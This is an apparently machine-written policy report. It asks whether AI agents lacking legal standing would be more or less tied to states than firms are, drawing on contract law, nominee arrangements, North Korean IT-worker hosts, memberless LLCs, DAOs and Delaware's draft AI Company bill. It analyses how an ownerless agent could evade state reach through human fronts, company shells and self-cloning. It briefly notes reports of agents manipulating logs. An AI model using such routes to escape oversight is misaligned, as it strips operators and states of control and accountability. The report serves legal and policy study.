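# Whether AI systems without legal standing would depend on host states more or less than firms do

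## What legal standing gives a firm, and what being anchored to a state means

Legal standing here means the capacity to own property, hold accounts, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. (Lawyers also use the term more narrowly, for a party's right to bring a given claim before a court.) Adults and companies have legal standing, but not AI agents, which are programs that choose and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that no AI system had yet received legal personhood.

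Writers on AI draw opposite conclusions from this lack of rights. Some infer that AI systems would be tied to states even more tightly than firms are, because an agent that cannot open an account or sign a lease needs someone who can, and that person is subject to a state's law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a start-up that hands its work to AI agents. The agent that buys market data needs a contract with the seller, and if the data never arrive, it may need a court to get the money back. Others infer that AI systems would escape state control. States find and discipline firms through registers, bank accounts and property, and an actor with none of these is harder to find and discipline. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a tax-filing program whose ownership has become obscure. Nobody pays tax on its income, so it can undercut rivals whose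 owners do.

Both inferences appear in *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026). Xu writes that everything today's agents do ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys, and then proposes a blockchain system in which agents would no longer need humans for any of these.

### What a firm gets and what the state gets back

Companies acquired legal standing for practical reasons. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, traces the practice back to medieval guilds and church bodies and names two purposes, continuity and the limiting of risk. The first modern case, according to Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, came in 1602, when the Dutch East India Company became able to own property, enter contracts and go to court as a single entity. Each of the powers that make up a firm's standing also gives the state a hold on the firm:

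- Title: a firm can own land, machines and patents, and courts will defend its ownership against others. Public registers record much of this property, which tells a creditor or a tax office what there is to seize.
- Accounts: a firm can keep money at a bank and pay through the banking system. Banks and card networks first ask for its registration and tax number, and a court can later order the bank to freeze the balance.
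- Enforceable contracts: suppliers and lenders will deal with a firm they have never met, because a court will hold it to its promises. The state thereby becomes the referee of the firm's business and can refuse to enforce what it has outlawed.
- Limited liability: shareholders can lose what they invested and no more. In return the firm has to register, and its own assets stay available to its creditors. Courts can still "pierce the corporate veil" and pursue the owners if they used the company for fraud.
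- The right to sue: a firm can take a defaulting customer to court. Others can sue the firm too, and they deliver the papers to its address for service, the official address that it must keep for the purpose.
- Continuity: a firm outlives its founders and survives the departure of its staff. Its debts and tax arrears survive with it.

A corporation has no body, but registration, designated agents and a headquarters give others a fixed point for identifying it, contacting it and imposing consequences on it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls this "addressability". A company also acts through its board, as Blycha and colleagues point out, and its officers can be personally liable for what they do on its behalf. A government that wants to stop a firm can therefore act against its property or the people who run it.

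Multinationals loosen some of these ties. A group can transfer its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and book profits there, a change made mostly on paper. Its customers, warehouses and staff stay where they were, and the state there can still fine the local subsidiary, seize its goods or close the market to it. The comparisons that follow assume a firm of this kind, which has some choice about where it pays tax and much less about where it sells.

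### Who answers for what an AI agent does

The law treats an AI agent as someone's property or tool. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for what it had told a customer. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible (*Moffatt v Air Canada*, 2024). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and new technology, published its final statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement is likewise based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on someone else.

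The United Nations body for trade law, UNCITRAL, put this view into its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that takes effect only where a state enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on another procedure. That person cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. The guide to the law lists factors that help identify the person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Attribution only links the act to a person, and other rules decide what that person owes. An optional article 8 lets a party disown an action that it could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or ought to have known that the action was unexpected.

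American law settled the contractual side of this long before today's AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 of the act contains a provision usually called the electronic-agent rule. Under the Massachusetts version, the Legislature's *Section 14*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

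Suppose a carmaker's program sends an order for parts to a supplier's program, which confirms the order and arranges delivery. The two companies have a contract, even though no human has read anything. A contract normally requires that somebody intended to make it. In their comment, the drafters find that intention in how people programmed and used the machines, and they describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. But they also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and expected that courts might read the definition accordingly.

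Under the rule, software can bind people but acquires no rights of its own, so it cannot demand the parts or sue over a late delivery. The act defines a "person" as an individual, a corporation, a government agency or some other legal or commercial entity, and a transaction as something that happens between persons. A program that acts for nobody seems to fall outside the rule, since it has no party to bind. A human agent also owes an employer loyalty and care, and the law can punish the agent for a breach. But an AI agent "can owe nothing", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so the duty has to move to someone such as the deployer.

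Lawyers agree more readily that some person must answer for what an AI agent does than on who that person should be. *Acting with AI* (2026) borrows a distinction from employment law. An employer who controls how the work is done is liable for an employee's wrongs, while a client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for an independent contractor's methods. By analogy, when a user names a goal and the agent chooses harmful means by itself, liability should go to the developer or deployer who left the agent so unconstrained, and not automatically to the user. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court held a company to the consequences of its trading algorithm, whether or not any human had foreseen the particular trades. The dissent called it a fiction to attribute a programmer's intention to an algorithm at the moment it runs, and Blycha and colleagues argue that this fiction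 gets harder to sustain as agents change their own behaviour. For anchoring, though, it matters little whether the user, the deployer or the developer is liable, because each is a person or firm that some state can reach.

Legislatures could change this. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should. Brakel, who also opposes the idea in an essay that appeared with the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, distinguishes "thin" from "thick" personhood. Thin personhood, which companies and a few rivers have, consists chiefly of the ability to own property, make contracts and sue or be sued. Thick personhood, which human citizens have, adds political rights such as the vote and free speech, although American courts protect some corporate speech too. Legal standing as defined above is thin personhood,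 so an AI system could in principle receive it without any of the political rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) counts this as an advantage of treating AI systems as fictional persons, as the law treats companies, because lawmakers could choose which rights and duties to attach. Legislators in several American states have moved to rule out personhood for AI systems, while Argentina's president has floated the idea of "non-human corporations".

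### Dependence, reach and stake

A host state is the state whose territory, courts, banks or infrastructure an actor uses. To say that an actor is anchored to its host state can mean any of three things:

- Dependence: how much of what the actor does needs the cooperation of the state's institutions, or of people subject to them.
- Reach: how easily the state can find, seize or stop the actor and its assets.
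- Stake: what the actor now gets from the state and would lose by defying it.

These measures were devised for this report and are not established legal terms. An ordinary firm scores high on all three, so it is easy to treat them as one.

Dependence, reach and stake can change separately, and even move in opposite directions. One of Fagan's examples is an automated newsletter that gathers articles from the web, mails them to subscribers and collects the fees. While a registered company runs it, the fees go into the company's own account and the tax office knows whom to contact. Suppose the company dissolves, but the program keeps running and the fees go through the account of a stranger who lends it for a commission. Dependence has gone up, because every payment now needs the goodwill of someone who could keep the money and whom the program could not sue. The state's reach has gone down,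 because it can freeze the account and question the stranger, but the records lead no further and the program may find another stranger. As for stake, the program legally owns nothing that the state could take from it.

Much of the disagreement about AI systems comes from inferring one of these measures from another. The argument that AI systems lack bank accounts and enforceable contracts is about dependence, while the argument that they lack registers and seizable property is about reach. Both could be true of the same agent. A third argument, that property rights would make AI systems easier to deter by giving them something to lose, is about stake.

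Software also differs from firms in a way that mostly affects how easily a state can enforce penalties against it. People cannot easily change their faces or social ties, which makes it hard for them to escape a penalty. Leibo and colleagues observe that an AI agent lacks this constraint and, if sanctioned, could clone itself and obtain new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", a new firm that continues an old one's business without its liabilities. Firms are easier to hold to account, however, because a phoenix company usually needs the same directors, and often the same premises and customers, which an investigator can look for.

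### Agents with an operator and agents without one

The discussion of attribution so far assumes that there is a person to attribute things to. An agent has an operator if an identifiable person or firm runs it and answers for it. The operator's property, accounts and address anchor the agent to a state indirectly, even when the operator temporarily loses control of it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including one on the AI company Hugging Face that July. Blycha and colleagues report that the state alleges OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The agents may have gone beyond what anyone intended, but California could still sue OpenAI.

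An agent without an operator is one that nobody controls or answers for, because someone released or abandoned it or because it escaped. Fagan writes that an AI system can lose the link to its owner through carelessness, deliberate concealment or unplanned behaviour. He also discusses a case from the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggests that nobody owns agents created by other agents without human instruction. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. These are thought experiments. Fagan says that untraceable ownership is not a significant problem today, because owners typically identify themselves to take the profits. Leibo and colleagues expect ownerless agents to become common, but they support this with scenarios rather than counts of such agents.

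Both papers propose ways to create the hold that states lack over these agents. Fagan would use property law. A program on a machine that one person or firm uses exclusively would belong to that user. A program in a commercial cloud would go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody, with a bounty if the program is not worth having. Leibo and colleagues turn to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. But unlike a ship, a program may be in several countries at once, as separate running copies. Either remedy also requires someone to find the program and get into the machine it runs on, so a state that cannot reach an agent would not gain that ability by declaring it property or a defendant.

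## Human fronts: acting through people who can own, sign and sue

An agent can leave ownership and signatures to its operator, if it has one. Otherwise it has to find a front, a person or company that holds title, signs or appears in court for someone who cannot or will not. The argument that AI systems would depend on states more than firms do rests largely on how a front could harm the agent.

A firm can sue a driver who sells its van. An AI agent has no such remedy against a human front who sells the van it uses, because the front is the registered owner. Xu observes that setting up a company or trust does not remove the problem, because these still need human directors or beneficiaries.

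Suppose an agent has earned $100,000 and needs a workshop. It must first find a front, a person who will buy one in their own name. The front cannot look the agent up in a company register, and neither can sue the other if the arrangement fails. Once the front has bought the building with the agent's money, the seller, the land registry and the tax office all treat the front as the owner. The front's creditors can seize the workshop, and the front's heirs can inherit it.

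The agent then sends instructions about whom to let in and which bills to pay. The front signs the electricity and insurance contracts, and is personally liable for the bills if the agent's money stops. The agent pays the front a regular fee for this. If a firm's manager ignores instructions, the firm can appoint another, and the building stays in the firm's name. But an agent that wants to replace its front needs that front's signature to transfer the building.

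If the front sells the workshop, the agent loses $100,000. If the front resigns, the building may end up under the control of someone with no reason to cooperate. If the front talks to the police or is arrested, the state also gains an address, bank records and a witness, and may then be able to reach the agent's money and machines as well as the front.

### What it costs to keep a front honest

An agent that cannot sue can still pay, and a short calculation gives the price of loyalty. Let A be what the front would gain by selling the asset and keeping the proceeds, and w the wage per month. The discount factor δ (delta) is the value today of a dollar that arrives next month, so with δ = 0.99 the front counts that dollar as 99 cents. A front who stays honest gets w now, δw next month, δ²w the month after and so on, which adds up to w/(1−δ). A front who sells gets A at once and no further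 wages. The front therefore stays honest if

w/(1−δ) ≥ A

For an asset of $100,000, the wage must be at least $1,000 a month. If a court would recover the asset with probability q, a dishonest front can expect to keep only (1−q)A, so the right side of the condition falls to that amount. With q = 0.8, a wage of $200 a month is enough.

The risk of arrests and quarrels pushes the wage up again. Suppose each month there is a 5% chance that the arrangement breaks up and leaves the front with neither wages nor asset. The front then values each month's wage at 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 of the previous one, and without courts it needs $5,950 a month. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what any real front would charge.

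| Situation | Calculation | Lowest monthly wage |
|---|---|---|
| No courts, stable arrangement | 0.01 × $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Court recovers the asset with probability 0.8 | 0.01 × $20,000 | $200 |
| No courts, 5% monthly chance of break-up | 0.0595 × $100,000 | $5,950 |
| Court as above, 5% monthly chance of break-up | 0.0595 × $20,000 | $1,190 |

The second row applies to a firm that uses a nominee in a country with good courts, and the first or third to an agent without standing. A wage of $1,000 a month is 12% of the asset's value each year, which a profitable business might be able to pay. A wage of $5,950 is 71%, and hardly any building earns that much. The agent would do better to have the front rent a workshop, since a dishonest tenant can steal little more than the deposit.

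States lower this price for anyone who can use their courts and raise it for anyone who has to hide from their police. The formula leaves out friendship, conscience and fear. Because w covers only the reward for loyalty, the agent also has to pay for the front's work and for any risk of prison. The formula also assumes the front trusts the agent to go on paying. A front who suspects the agent will vanish next year will discount the later wages heavily and ask for more now.

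### Nominee owners in China and the transfer of Alipay

Foreign investors in Chinese internet companies have relied on fronts for years, and on a large scale. China restricts foreign ownership in some sectors, and *The Alibaba IPO and How Chinese Companies Bypass Foreign Investment Restrictions* (Beddor 2014) describes how companies get around this. Chinese owners hold all of a local company, called a variable interest entity, so it can obtain the licences. It then signs contracts that pass its revenue and operational control to a second company, which the foreign investors own. The investors depend on these contracts because they have no title to the local company.

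In early 2021, the e-commerce group Alibaba was worth around $700 billion, and executives of Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group owned the entities that held Alibaba's critical licences. According to Fried and Kamar (2021), in *Alibaba*, such owners cooperate mostly to protect their pay and their jobs. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, had the most influence over both, though he owned less than 5% of the company. Through his control of Ant Group, he could have cut Alibaba off from the licences, at least for a time, and perhaps have seized them. Fried and Kamar see little prospect of enforcing an American judgment against him in China.

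Nominee ownership can evidently support a very large business even where courts offer weak protection, which counts against the view that fronts are useless without law. One reason may be that a licence alone is worth much less to a nominee than it is to Alibaba, which has the rest of the business, so A in the formula is small. Nominees are also loyal to whoever controls their income. An agent that pays its front through an intermediary would have to worry about the intermediary too.

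The dispute over Alipay, Alibaba's online payment business, shows how a group can lose an asset that is valuable on its own. In May 2011 Yahoo, which held 43% of Alibaba, disclosed that Alipay now belonged to a Chinese company owned mostly by Jack Ma. Alipay had left the group for $50 million, though some analysts valued it at $1 billion or more, according to Sinocism's excerpt from *Alibaba*, a book about the company.

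FashionNetwork's *Yahoo battle with China's Alibaba intensifies* reports that Yahoo, the largest shareholder, said the transfer took place in August 2010 and that it learned of it only on 31 March 2011, while Alibaba said its board had known since July 2009. Ma called the move "legal and 100 percent transparent" in *Alibaba head rejects Yahoo! protest over pay unit* (2011). Nakashima's *Alibaba CEO* (2011) reports his argument that Alipay had to be in Chinese hands to get its licence. It would therefore be unfair to treat the affair as a plain case of a front taking the property, although on Yahoo's account it learned of the transfer months afterwards.

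At δ = 0.99, a wage would have to be $9.5 million a month to outweigh a gain of $950 million, the difference between the analysts' lower figure and the price. The parties bargained. The *Framework Agreement* (2011), filed by Yahoo and dated 29 July 2011, names Alibaba, Yahoo, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Alipay and Ma among them. It provided compensation, but Yahoo's shares had fallen 22% in the meantime. Alibaba later held a right to part of Ant Group's profits, which it converted into a 33% stake in September 2019.

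As companies, Yahoo and SoftBank could hold shares, sign a settlement and enforce it. An AI agent in their place might also have bargained, if Ma had still needed something from it, but it could not have been a party to the agreement.

### The American hosts of North Korean IT workers

North Korean IT workers are closer to an agent without legal standing. They can do a programmer's job from abroad, but sanctions shut them out of the American market, and they cannot show an employer a lawful identity, address or bank account. US residents have supplied these, received the employer's laptop at home, let the worker use it remotely and in many cases taken the salary into their own accounts.

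Official sentencing documents give unusually exact prices for this service. The largest case brought in more than $17 million from 309 American companies and two international ones, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The judge ordered the host, Christina Chapman, to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged the North Koreans, according to Fortune (2025). The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) covers a network of six Americans who hosted hundreds of computers. Its *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026) covers two hosts who worked separately, and its *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (March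 2026) covers three men who had lent their own names.

| Hosts | Paid to the hosts | Income from the scheme | Hosts' share | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | $176,850 | over $17 million | about 1% | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | nearly $700,000 | over $5 million | about 14% | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |
| Erick Prince | $89,000 | over $943,000 | about 9% | 18 months |
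| Matthew Knoot | $15,100 | over $250,000 | about 6% | 18 months |
| Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay | at least $59,347 | about $1.28 million | about 5% | 12 months for Travis |

The honest-front condition may explain why the shares are low. A salary arrives in instalments, so the host never holds much of it at once. Knoot earned about $1,160 a month over roughly thirteen months. If he had received all the salaries and passed them on each month, he would have held about $19,000 at a time, and in a stable arrangement $190 a month would have been enough to keep him honest. The rest of his fee could pay for his work and some of the risk.

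None of these documents mentions a host who kept the workers' wages. That is only weak evidence that hosts were honest, because a cheated North Korean worker would be unlikely to complain to an American prosecutor, and the cases include only hosts who were caught. The North Koreans did lose money when their hosts were caught. Chapman had to forfeit $284,555.92 that she still owed them, and investigators took more than 90 laptops from her home.

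The penalties were out of proportion to the fees. Phagnasay, who earned at least $3,450, had to forfeit $681,926. All three men in his case described in their guilty pleas how the overseas workers had approached them, while Knoot lied to investigators and destroyed evidence. But the American authorities mostly reached people and property inside the United States. Eight of the Wangs' co-defendants were still at large when the court sentenced the two men.

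An FBI official said after Chapman's sentencing that even North Korea's government could not succeed without willing Americans like her. This supports the claim that an actor without lawful identity depends on people who have one. But such people were cheap to hire, and North Korea found many of them. After the authorities had disrupted 29 of these "laptop farms", SecurityWeek reported estimates that about 4,000 workers were bringing in $250 million to $600 million a year. The comparison with an AI agent is imperfect because the North Korean workers had a government's support, which an abandoned program would lack.

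### Fronts that serve AI systems

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that became known for its cryptocurrency holdings. People and a legal entity manage those holdings on its behalf, and it would have no claim against them if they kept the coins for themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless describes it as an autonomous chatbot that manages a social-media account and a crypto wallet.

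Qu and colleagues count Truth Terminal as a partial form of what they call a self-sovereign agent, a system that pays for its own operation and keeps running without human help. They point out that developers have built such systems to earn money. A developer who profits from a chatbot's fame has a reason to look after its funds. A stranger hired by an agent without an operator would lack this reason, so Truth Terminal is weak evidence of how such a stranger would behave.

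RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise for people to do errands and online tasks. Qu and colleagues expect that agents might employ people through such sites. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, but independent researchers found much less business than one would expect with that many workers.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had come through a channel meant for software, although a person can use such channels too. One account had posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation. The median offer was $25 per worker. Listings received a median of 29 applications, but requesters had filled only 0.8% of the advertised places by one of the paper's counts and about 2.4% by another.

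*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) uses a later snapshot, from 31 May, of 981 listings. All but one came from RentAHuman, and two rival sites were nearly empty. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the listings. After screening out advertisements and similar posts, YeckehZaare kept 779 real tasks. The sites labelled the requester as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 came from only 20 display names.

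The labels come from the users or the sites and do not prove that an AI system acted by itself. The listings also do not show whether anybody did the work or got paid. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore calls for repeated measurements on several platforms before anyone generalises from the early figures.

People will evidently apply to work for a client they cannot identify. This doesn't show that they would guard its property for years, because delivering a parcel for $25 involves almost no temptation. On RentAHuman, the worker may be at more risk than the client. When Mehta and Deshkumar tested the site, one of them completed a small task, and the requester neither accepted the application nor paid.

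### Unknowing fronts, many fronts and constant supervision

One reason to doubt that fronts would tie AI systems to states is that a front need not know whom it serves. There is good evidence of this for small tasks. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 300 of 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 that had come through software channels. The Justice Department also says that the North Korean schemes used both "witting and unwitting" third parties.

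A front could even cost less if they don't know they are working for an AI. Someone who believes the messages come from an ordinary employer will assume that the employer can sue, and will base their choice on how much they expect the employer to recover. In the example above, $200 a month would then be enough to keep them from selling the workshop. But the agent saves the other $800 only until the front learns that nobody can bring a claim, because selling then becomes the better choice. A person who holds a $100,000 building for an employer they have never met also has more reason to ask questions than a courier does.

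An agent could also use many fronts, each of whom holds little. Under the honest-front condition, this wouldn't reduce the total wages. Ten fronts holding $10,000 each would need $100 a month each, or $1,000 in total, the same as one front holding $100,000. But the agent would lose only $10,000 if one of them stole from it, rather than $100,000. The North Korean schemes included small fronts such as Salazar, who received as little as $4,500.

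More fronts also mean more people who could reveal the arrangement. If each of ten arrangements has an independent 5% chance of breaking up in a given month, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. In practice the risks may be linked. Kejia Wang supervised at least five other hosts, and in October 2024 investigators searched eight locations in three states as part of the same case. Some things, such as a single lawsuit or a licence, cannot be divided among fronts.

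The last reply is that copies of an AI system could watch a front at every hour, as a human employer cannot, though this would take computing power. Constant supervision helps if a front might otherwise steal unnoticed. If the agent would notice a theft only half the time and otherwise keep paying, the front needs twice the wage, or $2,000 a month in the first example. Perfect supervision lowers this to $1,000 but no further, because the basic condition already assumes that the agent notices every theft and stops paying at once. Even if a copy sees the front signing the deed of sale, it cannot ask a judge to block the sale.

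There is only weak evidence that agents supervise people more closely than human clients do. In YeckehZaare's data, 38.9% of listings with an agent or bot label asked for repeated work, availability or evidence, compared with 17.3% of those with a human label. When YeckehZaare removed the group of same-named accounts with the most agent listings, the agent or bot share fell to 8.3%, below the human share of 16.6%.

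Supervision would be more useful if the agent could act on what it saw. It could release money in small instalments, which keeps A low but does not work for a building. It could also have a second front register a loan against the workshop, so that the first could not sell it free of debt. This would rely on a land registry and a court, and the two fronts could still agree to sell the workshop and share the money.

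## Company shells and laws for companies run by AI

The front in the workshop example owned the building personally and could therefore sell it. The agent could instead ask the front to form a company and buy the building in the company's name. The company can hold the title, open a bank account, contract for electricity and sue a tenant. If it follows the agent's instructions, the agent gets most of what legal standing offers. But the company's owner can normally dismiss the manager, sell the company, or close it and keep what is left, so a front who owns the company can still take the workshop. Some lawyers have therefore asked whether a company could exist without an owner.

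### Companies without members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described one in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He started from the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners are its members. The members set its internal rules in a contract, the operating agreement, and the law leaves them great freedom over what to put in it. Bayern's method works as follows:

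1. A person forms an LLC by filing a short document with a state, and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to carry out the decisions of a particular computer system.
3. The person leaves the company without a successor.

The company then has no members and acts on the system's decisions. The system has no rights of its own, but the company can own the workshop, and there is no longer a person fronting for the system who could sell it.

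The third step is the doubtful one. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that some states have adopted, an LLC dissolves once it has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern replied that this rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The agreement could therefore let the company continue with no members. He also discussed a variant in which two LLCs are each other's only member, so neither is without a member.

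Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, treated Bayern's idea as a danger in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He defined an algorithmic entity as a company or other legal entity with no human controller. A program could use such an entity to trade and build up wealth without anyone knowing it was a program. LoPucki expected these entities to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies with human managers, who risk prison. He also thought the problem went well beyond one American statute, because most countries' company forms would let an algorithm take control, companies can move quickly to another legal system, and governments often do not know who controls the companies they register.

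Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), disputed this reading of the LLC statutes, arguing that it goes against their text and purpose and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. A memberless company would also face practical obstacles. A company generally has to appear in an American court through a lawyer, who would want to know whose instructions to take. An American bank has to identify a person who controls a company before opening its first account, and a memberless company could not truthfully name one. No court is known to have upheld a memberless company run by software.

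### Organisations that run on code

Courts have already dealt with organisations that run partly on code and are not registered anywhere. Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, hold crypto tokens, vote with them on proposals and use blockchain programs to carry out the results. One such organisation, the Ooki DAO, offered leveraged trading in cryptocurrencies. A company had built the service and handed control to the DAO in 2021. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the company hoped this would put the service beyond the reach of regulators.

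The CFTC, which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO itself in September 2022. The DAO had no address where it could be served, so the agency submitted the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge also had the agency serve the two founders as token holders. In December 2022 he ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association under California law, a category that also covers clubs and unions, and that the agency could sue it. Nobody appeared for the DAO. The default judgment of June 2023 imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered the closure of its website.

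The judgment weakens the idea that an organisation escapes the law by not registering. It is weaker evidence about whether a state can collect, since a default judgment only establishes what the defendant owes. The judgment also depended on people, because an association consists of its members and the founders were within the court's reach. An agent working alone without an operator would have no members whom a judge could treat as an association.

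Members of unregistered groups face more liability than shareholders do, because courts can treat them as partners, who are personally liable for the business's debts. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that Lido was a general partnership and several of its large investors were partners.

A few jurisdictions let DAOs register in a form that limits this liability. Wyoming has let them register as LLCs since 2021, and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) can help manage them. A Wyoming DAO company needs a registered agent (a person or firm in the state who accepts court papers), and it dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. The Marshall Islands passed a DAO statute in 2022, which also requires a local registered agent and requires that people with large shares of the votes be identified.

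Neither place designed its legal form for an AI system. An AI agent could still buy voting tokens under a pseudonym. If it held most of them, it could direct a registered company whose other members believed they were dealing with a person. Identity checks on large holders make this harder, though a front could pass them.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware has gone further than any other American state towards creating a type of company meant for AI. According to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. In 2025 the legislature asked the state's AI commission to work on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which participants may be exempt from some rules. GovTech reported that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of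 State, told the commission that an AI agent probably could not form an LLC because of the "human touches" in current rules.

The draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a company managed by an AI agent. An AIC could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It could pursue any lawful business except banking.

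An AIC would have exactly one member. The general definition allows the member to be a person or a Delaware company, but only companies and similar bodies could apply for the sandbox. The member's death, bankruptcy or dissolution would end the membership. An AIC without a member would dissolve, and the operating agreement could not change this rule. An AIC could not be the member of another AIC, so two AICs could not own each other. These rules close off Bayern's method for this type of company.

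The member would have to provide capital. The Secretary of State would set a minimum, and the company's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than that amount. The company would also have to hold at least the minimum in cash or short-term securities. If the minimum were $100,000 and the company owed $400,000, it would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or short-term securities.

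Under the draft, the company would own the assets and only the member could sue in the company's name, although WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* describes the agent as able to own assets and file lawsuits. The member could also change the agent's training and abilities, or dissolve the company at will and keep whatever remained after its debts were paid.

If an AIC owned the workshop, the agent would therefore still depend on someone who could close the business and take the building. The agent would manage the company, but its operator would have most of the powers that a dishonest front has. The member would owe the company loyalty and care, but the company could not sue over a breach unless the member brought the case. A creditor or the Attorney General could ask the court to step in, for instance if the company lacked capital, but the agent could not.

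The state would have its own means of control:

- Records: the agent would have to document every action in a signed record, and the Secretary of State's office could inspect the records on request.
- Address: the company would need a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware and more than 50 other clients that are not AICs.
- Customers: during the trial an AIC could deal only with companies and other organisations, and would first have to give them its member's name and contact details.
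- Time limits: the sandbox would last 30 months and each test at most 24. The whole act would expire 36 months after its enactment unless the legislature extended it.
- Closure: the Secretary of State could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC to dissolve, on reasonable grounds to suspect, among other things, a crime or business outside the approved purpose. A participant would have to show in advance that it was able to terminate its agent.

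Some of these controls depend on the agent's honesty because, as manager, it writes the record of its own conduct. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an overview by a Canadian law firm, notes recent reports of AI agents that manipulated logs and coordinated with one another. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, answered such worries by distinguishing a technical sandbox, which physically contains software, from a legal one. He compared the first to a firewall and the second to a fire code. The comparison is fair, but a legal sandbox still requires that the participant can switch the agent off.

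The main dispute is about liability. The member would not owe the company's debts merely for being its member. The member would lose this protection if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let the company do business outside its stated purpose. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, expects the protection to encourage the use of riskier models, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone and told Bloomberg Law that the state wants to define "where exactly liability lands".

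The draft protects creditors more than its critics tend to mention. The member would have to add capital whenever the company fell below the required level, and creditors could enforce this duty. If this duty is read literally, a large judgment against the company would push it below that level and oblige the member to pay in more. The member would then lose much of their protection from the company's debts, so courts would have to reconcile the duty with the clause that grants that protection. The draft also makes fault easier to prove by presuming that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts.

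Fasken reports that some critics see no need for the new form, because AI systems can already work inside companies that people run. In San Francisco, for example, an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff at a small shop, Andon Market.

The bill had not reached the legislature by late November 2026. Krista Griffith, a representative on the subcommittee, said in October that the full AI commission still had questions about the draft. The next session begins in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

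On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer that the proposal could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". He asked for documents by 9 November. Meyer noted that the letter had come days before an election and said he would wait for the political winds to die down. Democrats then won the House and will take control in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Comer will therefore lose the chairmanship, and his successor will decide whether the inquiry continues.

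### Argentina's automated companies

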